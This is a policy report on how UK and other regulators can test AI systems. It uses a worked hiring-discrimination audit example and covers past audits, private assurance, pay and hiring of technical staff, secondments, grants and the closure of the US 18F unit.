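There is a good case for AISI supporting regulators, because it has staff, tools and access to unreleased models that no sector regulator can match. One good test of a model could also serve several regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI go beyond testing models before release. It would also help private assurance firms become trusted providers and set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those requirements. Regulators would benefit indirectly by having a list of competent testers to turn to. The proposal would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

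But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset and who could earn more in industry. They think AISI should not fund research or lead the government's own use of AI. The same concern applies to regulators' casework. Assigning two people to each of the 19 regulators that the government asked for AI plans would take 38 people, more than a third of AISI's technical staff if it has 100. Most would also have to learn an unfamiliar sector before they could help much.

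American policy has leaned towards a narrow role for government AI institutes. According to MeriTalk, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wanted NIST to focus on standards and a common framework for evaluating AI, not on sector-specific matters. With $10 million a year, NIST's CAISI could hardly take on sector-specific work anyway. A regulator needs its own testers to get much use from a common framework.

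I think the warning is right about casework but not about building tests. Three AISI engineers could spend six months with Bank of England staff building a simulated bank that includes defenders, old systems and shared suppliers. This would take 18 person-months of AISI's time, and AISI could then run the simulation on each new model. The Bank would learn far more from the results than from a general warning, and AISI would not have to investigate any firms. But AISI would need the Bank to lend it people who know how a bank's systems fit together, and those people are scarce too.

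## How does a shared team test a system that a regulated firm uses?

Most of the systems that sector regulators need to test are much narrower than Mythos. They sort job applications or score loan applicants, and the regulator wants to know whether they treat applicants lawfully. A shared team can do a lot of this work, because comparing how a model treats two groups takes much the same skills in banking as in recruitment. But the team needs a regulator to say at the start which rule matters and to decide at the end whether the firm broke it.

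### Three kinds of audit

The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits. A governance audit checks whether a firm has suitable policies for a system and follows them. For a hiring tool, an auditor might read the risk assessment and ask who can overrule the tool.

An empirical audit measures what a system does, using its inputs and outputs. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts online. A technical audit examines the data, code or methods inside the system. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the lowest rates.

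An empirical audit can show that a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but usually not why. The DRCF suggests using it as a first step before a technical audit, which takes more time and deeper access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six inspection methods for regulators of online platforms, and only the code audit involves reading the program. The others include surveying users and creating fake users, called "sock puppets", to record how the platform treats them.

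### An invented case, step by step

The following case is invented. A supermarket chain has bought a tool that reads job applications and selects people for interview. Several rejected women complain to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Britain, and the EHRC asks a shared team of testers for help.

| Step | In this case | Shared team | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
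| Legal requirement | No unjustified disadvantage for women | Advises on what it can measure | Chooses and interprets the rule |
| Measurable question | Does the tool select a smaller share of women than of men for the same kind of job? | Defines the measure and the sample size | Checks that the measure fits the rule |
| Data request | A year of applications, scores and decisions | Lists the data it needs | Uses its powers to demand them |
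| Test | Compare the selection rates | Runs the test | Explains how hiring works in the sector |
| Firm's reply | The chain defends its criteria | Checks the technical claims | Judges the business reasons |
| Finding | Unlawful or not | Reports the result and its uncertainty | Decides, and orders any remedy |

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule. If the women had complained to the ICO, the ICO would have started from data protection law, and the team might have had to examine something else, such as whether the tool needs all the information it collects.

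The lawyers and testers also have to agree on what "select" means. If recruiters change the tool's list before sending invitations, the share of women the tool recommends may differ from the share who get interviews. The DRCF points out that regulators care about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review, so the team should measure both shares.

For each application, the data request should ask for the date, the job, the tool's version and score, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's sex. The EHRC will need an information gateway to pass confidential records to the team. The supplier may hold some of the data, and the chain may never have asked applicants for their sex.

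### How much data to ask for

Suppose the tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), many suppliers of hiring tools use the rule as a minimum standard.

The gap could still be due to chance. If 400 men and 400 women applied, the tool selected 80 men and 60 women, or 17.5% of all applicants. The team divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce:

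z = 0.05 / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 1.86

If the tool had the same underlying selection rate for both sexes, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 6% of tests (p ≈ 0.06). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%, so this result narrowly misses. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same observed selection rates, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in 300 tests (z ≈ 2.94, p ≈ 0.003).

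The result can therefore depend on how much data the regulator requests. At these rates, the gap becomes significant at about 444 applicants in each group. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the chain each year at a steady pace, the regulator will find a significant gap in a full year of data but not in five months of data.

The team should calculate the sample size before the EHRC sends its request, because the firm has little reason to point out that a sample is too small. If the two groups' true rates are 20% and 15%, a test with 400 applicants in each group will miss the gap more than half the time, and a test with 1,000 in each will miss it about one time in six. But a larger request exposes more people's personal information, so the regulator needs to be able to explain why it wants that much.

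The four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores sample size. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool selects four men and three women, the ratio is also 0.75, but selecting one more woman would close the gap. With 20,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 20% and 19%, the gap is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01) even though the tool easily passes the rule.

Reporting the gap with a range of uncertainty is more informative. With 400 applicants in each group, the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group, the range is about 2 to 8 points.

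### What a significant gap leaves open

A significant gap makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. Men and women may have applied for different jobs. Suppose the tool selects 25% of applicants for delivery jobs and 10% of applicants for shop jobs, whatever their sex. If two thirds of the men but only one third of the women apply for delivery jobs, the tool still selects 20% of the men and 15% of the women overall. The team can check this only if the request covered which job each person applied for.

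Making more comparisons also raises the risk of a false finding. Even if the tool treats all groups alike, a team that compares ten unrelated pairs of groups has a 40% chance of finding at least one gap that looks significant. The team should decide in advance which comparisons to make, or require stronger evidence when it makes many. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the tool treats the groups alike, especially if the sample was small.

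Suppose the gap remains when the team compares people who applied for the same jobs, and the chain replies that the tool marks down applicants with long breaks in employment because they tend to leave sooner. Women are more likely to have taken breaks to look after children, so this criterion could explain the gap, but the chain may have a legitimate reason for using it.

The shared team can test the chain's claim with a technical audit, in which it reruns the tool without the criterion and measures what share of women the tool selects and how well it predicts who will stay. If the share of women selected rises to 19% and the predictions are almost as good, the chain will find the criterion hard to justify. If the predictions become much worse, the EHRC has to weigh the disadvantage to women against the chain's need for staff who stay. That is a legal judgement, so the testers would have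 little more to contribute.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how well the government spends money and carries out policy, works rather like a shared team, because it audits the police, benefits offices and ministries. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented a framework for auditing algorithms that the court developed in consultation with many government organisations. The government had no such set of basic requirements of its own.

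*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use. The auditors chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses, carried a high risk if used carelessly, and came from different fields. Some were simple, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of a decision, such as whether someone should receive housing benefit.

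The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Those three were the algorithms for judging medical fitness to drive, matching traffic fines to number plates and checking benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its algorithm for checking passport photographs and could not independently verify that it judged their quality correctly.

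These are mostly the findings of a governance audit. The Court found that the police did not check for bias, but its published summary does not report whether the forecasts were biased. The Court could compare organisations as different as the police and a benefits office because some questions, such as who has access to the data, are the same everywhere. A shared team could investigate those questions with little knowledge of the sector.

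The state secretary for digitisation immediately promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations concerned. But the Court found the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office later counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of around half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. In February 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) complained that periodic audits were still too rare even though frameworks existed, and called for a legal duty to audit risky algorithms. Many local audit offices can afford only one or two investigations a year, on any subject. A framework saves them the work of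 designing an audit, but they still need people to carry it out.

### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited suppliers of AI tools that find, screen and assess job candidates. The suppliers took part voluntarily. ICO auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and privacy staff, covering the same topics at each company. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

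This was mainly a governance audit, but it was fairly technical because the auditors looked closely at the suppliers' own tests. One supplier had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". Another had tried to keep its training and test data separate but could not clearly show how, so the test could have missed errors. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.

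Several suppliers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and some used these guesses to test for bias. The ICO found the guesses too inaccurate for this. They worked only for broad categories such as "Asian", and narrower groups would probably have been too small to measure anyway. In the supermarket case, if guessing from names misclassifies some women as men and some men as women, the measured gap will usually shrink, and even 1,000 applicants in each group may not be enough to detect it.

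The auditors made 296 recommendations. The suppliers fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest, but how much they then changed is less certain. The ICO (2024) said in its press release that it had "confirmed that its recommended actions were implemented". In its report, however, it describes follow-up only with certain companies that had significant outstanding problems, and confirms that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations.

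The ICO later turned from suppliers to employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, it spoke to more than 30 who had volunteered. It found that many were probably letting automated systems make hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that they needed stronger safeguards. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the ICO wrote to 16 organisations, which committed to acting on its recommendations. The ICO describes this work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", so it adds little evidence about the regulator's ability to test a tool. The accompanying guidance, *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, suggests that employers run trials and ask developers about their fairness tests, which leaves most of the testing to the companies.

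### American tests of credit models

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) built alternatives to lenders' models. It had hired technologists, including data scientists and software engineers, to work with its examiners, lawyers and economists. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described what these mixed teams had found at credit card and car lenders.

At the credit card lenders, the teams first compared outcomes and found that Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely than white applicants to get a card and paid more when they did. Certain credit scoring models contributed to these gaps. The teams then used open-source software to look for models that would reduce the gaps, keeping each lender's credit strategy, machine-learning algorithm and external settings the same. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce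 the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

The examiners did not order the lenders to adopt these particular models, but told them to search for less discriminatory alternatives, document the business needs each model served, and record how an alternative would affect accuracy. The lenders had begun to do so by the time the bureau published its report.

Some car lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables and had no adequate process for checking whether any of them stood in for race or another protected characteristic. They also had not checked whether the reasons they gave rejected applicants were accurate. They later updated their policies and sent the bureau reports on their efforts to validate those reasons.

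This is the strongest of the three examples of technical testing, because the examiners tested the models themselves and then looked for a remedy. But the CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the number of models it tested or the size of the gaps, so outsiders can't check the results.

The CFPB has since abandoned disparate impact, the legal basis for this kind of test. Under this American doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In spring 2026 the bureau told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a final rule removed the doctrine from the federal credit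 regulations, effective 21 July.

Civil rights and community groups are challenging the rule in court. Rouzer (2026) announced one such lawsuit on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that states including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules against discrimination. A state regulator could still use the CFPB's method. The bureau could repeat every calculation and find the same gaps, but under the new rule those gaps alone would not show that a lender had broken federal credit law.

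### Judging a testing team by its work

Public descriptions of shared units often give staff numbers, but these are weak evidence of whether a unit can test anything. The EU's scientific panel has 60 experts, but as of early November 2026 no national authority was publicly known to have used them. Better evidence is whether a team has completed tests, built tools that others can use, produced repeatable results, and led firms to change their systems.

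| Audit | Completed work | Reusable tools | Repeatability | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government algorithms, 2022 | Nine algorithms checked against basic requirements | Published framework | Other auditors can apply the same requirements | Ministry promised action; two organisations' replies worried the auditors |
| UK recruitment tools, 2024 | Several suppliers audited, mainly through documents and interviews | Published questions for employers buying a tool | Same topics at each supplier, but findings describe one moment | All recommendations at least partly accepted; evidence of full implementation is mixed |
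| US credit models, 2025 | Models tested at card and car lenders; number unpublished | Open-source methods | Others can reuse the methods but can't check the results without the lenders' data | Lenders began searching for fairer models before the rule changed |

The Dutch auditors did best on reusable tools. They intended their framework to help other auditors assess algorithms consistently, and the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European state auditors, includes it in its online catalogue. According to the DRCF, the audit offices of the UK, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany had already worked together on a white paper and catalogue for auditing machine learning in 2020. Public auditors in different countries can therefore share methods without forming a single organisation.

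Repeatability matters because an audit describes a system at one moment. Some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the DRCF warns that retraining can introduce new biases. If the shared team keeps its code and a clear record of its data request, it can rerun the supermarket test after each major update for much less money than it spent on the first test.

The changes firms make are the hardest to assess. A firm can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, or rewrite a policy without changing the model. The most convincing evidence would be a second test showing a smaller gap, for example that the supermarket tool's selection rate for women had risen from 15% to 19%. None of the three regulators or auditors seems to have published such a before-and-after measurement.

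### Buying tests from private firms

A regulator without enough testers can also buy tests. The FCA can commission a report on a firm from an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", and Ofcom has a similar power under online safety law. In *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023), the DRCF's four regulators called the growing market for private audits an important part of the overall system. A private auditor might be able to test the supermarket tool while the shared team is busy with another case.

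The quality of such tests is uncertain. In 2022, people in the auditing industry told the DRCF that the market risked becoming a "wild west", which anyone could enter without showing that their work was good. Some people the DRCF consulted also found existing standards too vague to test against. The DRCF concluded that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance.

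The ICO found that one supplier of a candidate search tool did no bias testing itself and relied on an external organisation, which used only artificial data. Artificial data can reveal some faults but may leave out the patterns in real applications that cause bias. The ICO's auditors recommended testing with accurate and adequate information. A regulator that bought the same test and had nobody able to question its design might have accepted the result.

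The DRCF acknowledged that a regulator gives up some control when it delegates oversight, and called delegation a weaker form of regulation. In return, the regulator can cover more systems than its own staff could. The DRCF preferred that private audits add to regulators' own work rather than replace it.

A regulator that replaces its own testers with a private firm may find the decision hard to reverse. If the firm owns the test questions and code, the regulator has to go back to it after every update and pay what it asks. The regulator's staff get less practice and become worse at spotting a poor test. The firm may also hope to win business from the companies it examines, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

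Accreditation is the usual proposed answer to these concerns. Regulators, or a body they trust, would approve auditors who met set standards and withdraw approval from those who fell short. The DRCF raised this possibility in 2022, and its AI Audit Skill Share group plans to look at certification and accreditation. The standards could require auditors to declare their other clients, use real data where the law allows, and work out the sample size before requesting data. But someone at the regulators would need to know enough to write or approve the standards, and even a good certificate could be out of date after the model is next retrained.

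Accreditation would limit dependence more if approved private auditors had to hand over their code, data and results so that a shared team could repeat some of their tests. Suppose these auditors carry out 40 tests a year, ten of them unsound, and the shared team repeats four chosen at random. The team has about a 70% chance of picking at least one unsound test. Repeating tests also keeps its own staff in practice.

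## Can shared units recruit, borrow and keep experts?

A shared team that repeats private auditors' tests needs people who can run those tests themselves. Technology companies want the same people and pay them far more. AISI competes better than most British public bodies because it can pay special allowances and skip the usual recruitment process. Sector regulators have mostly had to rely on ordinary salaries, borrowed staff and one-off grants.

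### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five pay levels for technical staff. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for research scientists and engineers that was online in August 2026, lists a salary of £65,000 to £75,000 a year at the lowest level and £145,000 at the highest. Nearly half of the top salary is a technical allowance on top of a base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at the top level it is worth about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the whole salary.

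The FCA's closest equivalent is probably a job on AI Live Testing, its scheme for helping firms test AI systems for use in financial markets. In July 2025 the FCA offered £57,700 to £68,000 for such a job in London. A year later, it advertised for an *AI Analyst* at up to £80,000 and a *Markets Data Scientist* at up to £86,000.

Anthropic advertised a research engineering job in London at £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. The job is closely comparable to AISI's posts, since both employers wanted engineers to study how to control AI systems that misbehave.

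The EU AI Office has less freedom over pay than AISI, because the EU institutions share common pay scales. It has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff. In their highest function group, basic pay runs from a little over €4,000 to nearly €9,000 a month. People who move to Brussels from abroad usually get another 16%, and staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so their take-home pay is better than one would expect from basic pay alone.

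AISI's pay is also unusually high for the British government. MI5, MI6 & GCHQ's *NCSC Cyber Physical AI Researcher* (2026) offered a salary of £45,841 at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), about £19,000 less than AISI's lowest technical salary.

| Post | Date of advert or scale | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, AI researcher | August 2026 | £45,841 |
| FCA, AI testing | July 2025 | £57,700–£68,000 in London |
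| FCA, AI analyst | August 2026 | £59,200–£80,000 in London |
| FCA, markets data scientist | June 2026 | £66,600–£86,000 in London |
| AISI, technical staff | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| EU AI Office, contract agent | 2025 | Roughly €50,000–€105,000 before allowances |
| Anthropic, research engineer | January 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 in London, plus shares |

An FCA tester on £68,000 would gain between £17,000 and £27,000 a year by moving to AISI's second level. An AISI researcher on £145,000 would gain at least £105,000 a year by moving to Anthropic, though not many could make that move. Anthropic warned applicants that it was prioritising its San Francisco teams and might not reply to London applicants unless they were an unusually strong fit.

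AISI's offer is also slowly getting worse. Total salaries for its top three levels were the same in August 2026 as in JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, an April 2025 listing. AISI had raised base pay by almost £6,000 but cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff gained a slightly larger pension and no extra cash.

A few people in government earn much more than AISI's published pay scale. In 2025/26, 13 employees of AISI's parent department and its agencies earned more than the department's highest-paid director, and one received £312,000, according to DSIT's accounts. The accounts do not list these employees' teams, so it is unclear whether any of them work at AISI.

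### Hiring outside the usual rules

Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this process, can allow exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them. It has defined ten categories of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

In 2024, AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help with recruitment. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission responded with a pilot of "Class Approvals". It approved a type of role and a selection method, and AISI could then appoint a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported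 regularly on its appointments, and the Commission later allowed it to make more. The Commission has since given similar approvals to other organisations, which it does not name.

The account explains how AISI obtained more freedom but gives no figures for how many people AISI hired or how long each appointment took. The one-week figure describes the job market AISI was competing in, and AISI may not have matched it, especially for posts that need security vetting. AISI tells applicants that the two more common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten.

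Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, but they cite the Commission's article as their evidence, so theirs is not an independent finding. The backgrounds of AISI's staff are better evidence. AISI says its technical staff have experience from companies, universities and nonprofit labs, and that its leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

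Some regulators use exceptions too. The Civil Service Commission's *January 2026 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists a director of data whom the water regulator Ofwat appointed for 24 months. The Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) records a 24-month secondment of Professor Alastair Denniston to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Denniston chairs the MHRA's commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

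But these rules do not affect every regulator. The staff of the FCA, Ofcom and the ICO are not civil servants, so those regulators can already hire without the Commission's permission. If the FCA struggles to find testers, faster approvals will not help it. It would have to offer more interesting work or higher pay, which it can fund by raising the fees it charges the firms it regulates.

### Fixed terms

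A fixed term makes it easier to approve an unusual appointment, because a mistake will not last for decades, but it also sets a date for the expert to leave. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that AISI appointed its head of testing in April 2025 for 24 months, so the appointment ends in spring 2027. The government can sometimes extend such terms, as it did in October 2025 for an adviser on AI and robotics. The European Commission can generally keep a contract agent of this kind for no more than six years.

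Suppose a shared team has 12 testers, and each needs four months to learn the regulators' work. If they stay for two years, the team hires six people a year, and about two of the 12 are still learning at any time. If they stay for four years, the team hires three people a year, and only about one is still learning. Doubling the length of stay therefore adds about one trained tester without adding a salary.

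Short terms have some advantages in a field that changes this fast. Someone who joins from a developer will know how companies currently train models, and people may accept a pay cut for two years that they would not accept for ten. A team could keep a few permanent staff to run the test library and hire others on fixed terms to update it.

### How long people stay and where they go

AISI does not seem to publish its staff turnover, but the accounts of its former parent department, DSIT, show that 12.8% of the department's core staff left in 2025/26. About half of them moved to other civil service jobs, and 6.3% of staff left the civil service altogether, compared with 7.1% across the whole civil service a year earlier.

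These figures are of almost no use for judging AISI, because its technical staff made up only about 3% of the department. Even if 40 of 100 AISI researchers had left during the year, they would have accounted for only about one percentage point of the 12.8%. The department also relied on contractors. On 31 March 2026, it had 253 who earned at least £245 a day, and 183 of them had been there for less than a year.

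In a summer 2026 job advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described pay, reward and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The person hired would help develop "non-standard reward approaches" for staff with globally scarce skills. The job itself paid £44,620, because AISI's higher pay scale is for technical staff.

A few senior departures from AISI are public. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI and became its chief scientist. After about two years in post, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* a move back to California for family reasons, and plans to start a nonprofit that will research how to make AI systems act as people intend. Irving called AISI a favourite job and planned to stay on as an adviser. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, moved to a more senior government job. *DSIT offers £174k for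 AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Ilott had been DSIT's interim director general for AI since August 2025. Jade Leung gave up a full-time post at AISI to become its vice-chair.

None of the three went straight to a large AI company, and at least two kept a formal link with AISI. But senior people have different job options from young engineers, so these cases are a poor guide to the other 100 or so technical staff. DSIT approved all 33 applications it received in 2025/26 from staff who needed permission to take outside jobs, 12 of them with conditions. Its totals do not show how many of the 33 came from AISI or where they went.

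### Does AISI drain the regulators?

AISI's success in hiring has not visibly given sector regulators more experts of their own. Regulators can use its published findings and free testing software, but there is no public record of AISI researchers moving to the FCA, Ofcom or the MHRA.

Staff could well move from regulators to AISI. An FCA tester could earn at least 25% more at AISI's second pay level, and would work with unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. AISI does recruit from elsewhere in government. For its pay and reward job, it invited civil servants to apply on loan and staff of some other public bodies to apply on secondment.

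Even a few such moves would matter, because the regulators' teams are small. If one of a regulator's four testers leaves for AISI, the regulator loses a quarter of its testing staff, while AISI's technical staff grows by about 1%. The regulator may also lose the only person who knows where it keeps the test questions for the savings chatbot.

There are some reasons to doubt that this happens often. The department told the Commission that the skills AISI needed "could not be found across government", which suggests that it expected to hire from outside. Any body that wants an exception has to make such a claim, but the backgrounds of AISI's staff broadly support it. Much of AISI's work on cyberattacks and the control of AI agents also needs different skills from testing whether a chatbot gives sound advice on pensions.

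AISI could offset some of the harm by passing on good applicants it has no room for. It already tells people who send an expression of interest that it may contact them about a role at "a related government team". Regulators could ask to be counted among those teams, which would take AISI almost no effort. A software engineer who just misses a job on advanced cyber tests might be well suited to auditing recruitment tools for the ICO. The ICO would still have to persuade that engineer to accept its salary.

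### How a secondment works

Suppose Ofcom lends an engineer to the FCA for six months to help test the savings chatbot. Ofcom remains the employer and usually keeps paying the salary, and the FCA refunds some or all of it. An FCA manager sets the engineer's tasks. The engineer can read the conversation logs the FCA obtained from the firm, if the FCA's rules allow, but cannot take them back for an Ofcom case without an information gateway.

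When the engineer returns to Ofcom, the FCA keeps whatever it asked for before the loan ended. At a minimum, it needs the code, the test questions with their reference answers, and a note on what went wrong. It also needs someone on its own staff who has run the test at least once, because written instructions usually leave out something important. Ofcom gets back an engineer who has learned how a financial regulator investigates a firm. But the two regulators together have no more engineers than before, and Ofcom has had one fewer for six months.

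Borrowing experts from outside government adds people, but it can create conflicts of interest. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs a fellowship for mid- to late-career experts, who spend 12 months working part time on government policy. It advertised 33 placements for the group due to start in autumn 2026, eight of them on AI. Applicants needed an employer and a link with one of nine partner organisations, such as the Royal Society or the trade body techUK.

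Fellows stay on their employer's payroll but must follow the Civil Service Code and pass background checks. The department refunds the employer for the fellow's time, up to the pay for an equivalent civil service job. The scheme therefore costs the employer nothing only if the fellow earns no more than that limit, although the department described it to employers as a "zero-cost professional development opportunity". Suppose the limit is £60,000 for a full-time year and two fellows each give two days a week. A university that pays its lecturer £60,000 gets back the full £24,000 that those days cost. A company that pays its engineer £150,000 also gets back £24,000, but those days cost it £60,000, so it pays the remaining £36,000 itself.

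The scheme is therefore likely to attract academics, and companies with some other reason to take part. Regulators also need people who have recently built large models, but most of these people work for companies that would lose a lot of money on the exchange.

A fellow who works two days a week for 44 weeks works 88 days in total. If the first 20 go on checks, computer access and learning how the team works, 68 remain. That is enough to design a good test of a firm's system, but the fellow will have left by the time the firm updates it the following year.

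The placements were also in the department itself and in the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. One fellow would work on AI and regulatory reform, and another would work with a forum of regulators on quantum technology, but none of the 33 would join a sector regulator. In July 2026, before the placements were due to start, the government moved the department's functions elsewhere.

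### Exchanges, mentoring and American loans

The DRCF aims its schemes at less experienced staff. In 2024/25 its members lent graduates to one another and to the forum's core team, to teach them about several kinds of regulation early in their careers. The DRCF also started a digital skills mentoring programme with the UK Regulators Network, an association of economic regulators. The programme had 37 participants and covers both policy and technical skills. Training sessions for the four members' staff, on subjects such as AI assurance and the FCA's duties towards consumers, drew more than 1,000 attendees over the year.

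These schemes are cheap and help people learn whom to call at another regulator, but they are unlikely to produce testers. A graduate who has spent some months at Ofcom may know its rules well and still be unable to check a firm's training data. The DRCF counts participants and attendees, but has not reported how many went on to work on an AI audit or were still at a regulator two years later.

American agencies have borrowed experts on a much larger scale under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A federal agency can borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for another two. The two employers negotiate who pays. The agency can agree to cover a salary above its own pay scale, so it can borrow people it could not afford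 to hire under its normal rules.

Borrowing experts can be expensive. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, depends heavily on borrowed scientists to run its programmes. Its inspector general calculated in 2013 that 184 of them cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent federal employees would have, or roughly $36,000 each. The audit did not attempt to value the fresh scientific knowledge they brought. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the government's personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on the use of these staff loans.

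| Scheme | Who takes part | Terms | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCF graduate exchange | Graduates at the four members | Loans between members and to the core team | None on later careers or audits |
| DRCF mentoring | 37 people in 2024/25 | Mentoring alongside their normal jobs | Number of participants |
| UK government fellowship | Experts from universities and companies | 12 months part time; government refunds pay up to civil service rates | Testimonials from fellows |
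| US loans under the 1970 act | Staff of universities, other governments and some nonprofits | Two years, extendable to four; employers agree who pays | One agency's extra costs; incomplete national data |

The fellows' testimonials appear in a brochure meant to attract applicants, so they are bound to be favourable, but Asiya Khan's is still informative. Khan, of the University of Plymouth, joined a government team on AI risk part time and moved to AISI in a reorganisation. Khan helped develop methods for measuring AI harms and frameworks for recording risks from autonomous robots. A team can keep using such methods and frameworks after a fellow leaves, if somebody there knows how they work.

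None of these schemes offers good evidence that a regulator became better at testing AI systems. A simple check would be to ask the host a year after each loan whether its own staff have rerun the borrowed expert's test without help.

### What short-term grants bought

Ministers have also given regulators money directly. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government unit that tries to remove regulatory barriers to new technology, reported in October 2025 that its AI Capability Fund was providing up to £3.6 million, just over a third of the £10 million that the previous government promised in February 2024 for regulators' AI skills.

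Several awards funded the DRCF's digital library and the in-house AI tools described earlier. The Civil Aviation Authority will also try out AI assistants and simulators that could make it easier to approve new drones safely.

Two projects could teach regulators more about examining other people's systems, because staff should get to see how a system behaves before it is widely used. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is running a sandbox for AI in nuclear installations, and the ICO is preparing for real-world tests of AI technologies that protect personal data. Another research project concerns self-driving vehicles in ports, airports and factories.

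£3.6 million would pay for 45 testers for one year or nine for five years, assuming each costs £80,000 a year including pensions and other costs. But a regulator can't sensibly create permanent jobs with a grant that may not be renewed. It can buy a tool or a research report, which it will still have when the money runs out. The terms of the grant therefore favour software over staff, even if the regulator most needs staff. It would also be unfair to judge the fund only as a programme for training auditors, because its stated aim was to find out how AI could make regulators more productive.

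The Innovation Office supported the Food Standards Agency with a £3 million grant to build the skills it needs to assess new kinds of food, such as meat grown from cells. One regulator therefore got nearly as much for a single difficult technology as the AI fund spread over at least six organisations. The agency now offers companies one-to-one advice before they apply, and seven businesses moved to the next stage of authorisation within six months. These results come from the Innovation Office's report on its own programme, and they measure the speed of approvals more than the quality of the safety checks.

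### The closure of 18F

A shared team can hire well and still disappear quickly. The US government set up 18F in 2014 inside its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). Its designers and engineers helped other agencies build websites and software and manage technology contracts, and those agencies paid for their time. Staff usually joined for two years and could stay for up to four.

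On 1 March 2025 the GSA told 18F's staff, around 90 people, that it was closing the unit. GSA managers had classed the unit's work as non-critical. Former employees said they lost access to their computers immediately, so they could not hand over their projects properly. Agencies that had relied on 18F had to finish the work themselves or find contractors.

The GSA closed 18F even though it had paying customers. Its finances had been weak for years. In 2016, the GSA's inspector general reported that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch because it did not recover its costs. But the closure came during a wider effort to cut the federal workforce, and a unit that broke even might have closed too. No law had created 18F, so the GSA could close it without asking Congress.

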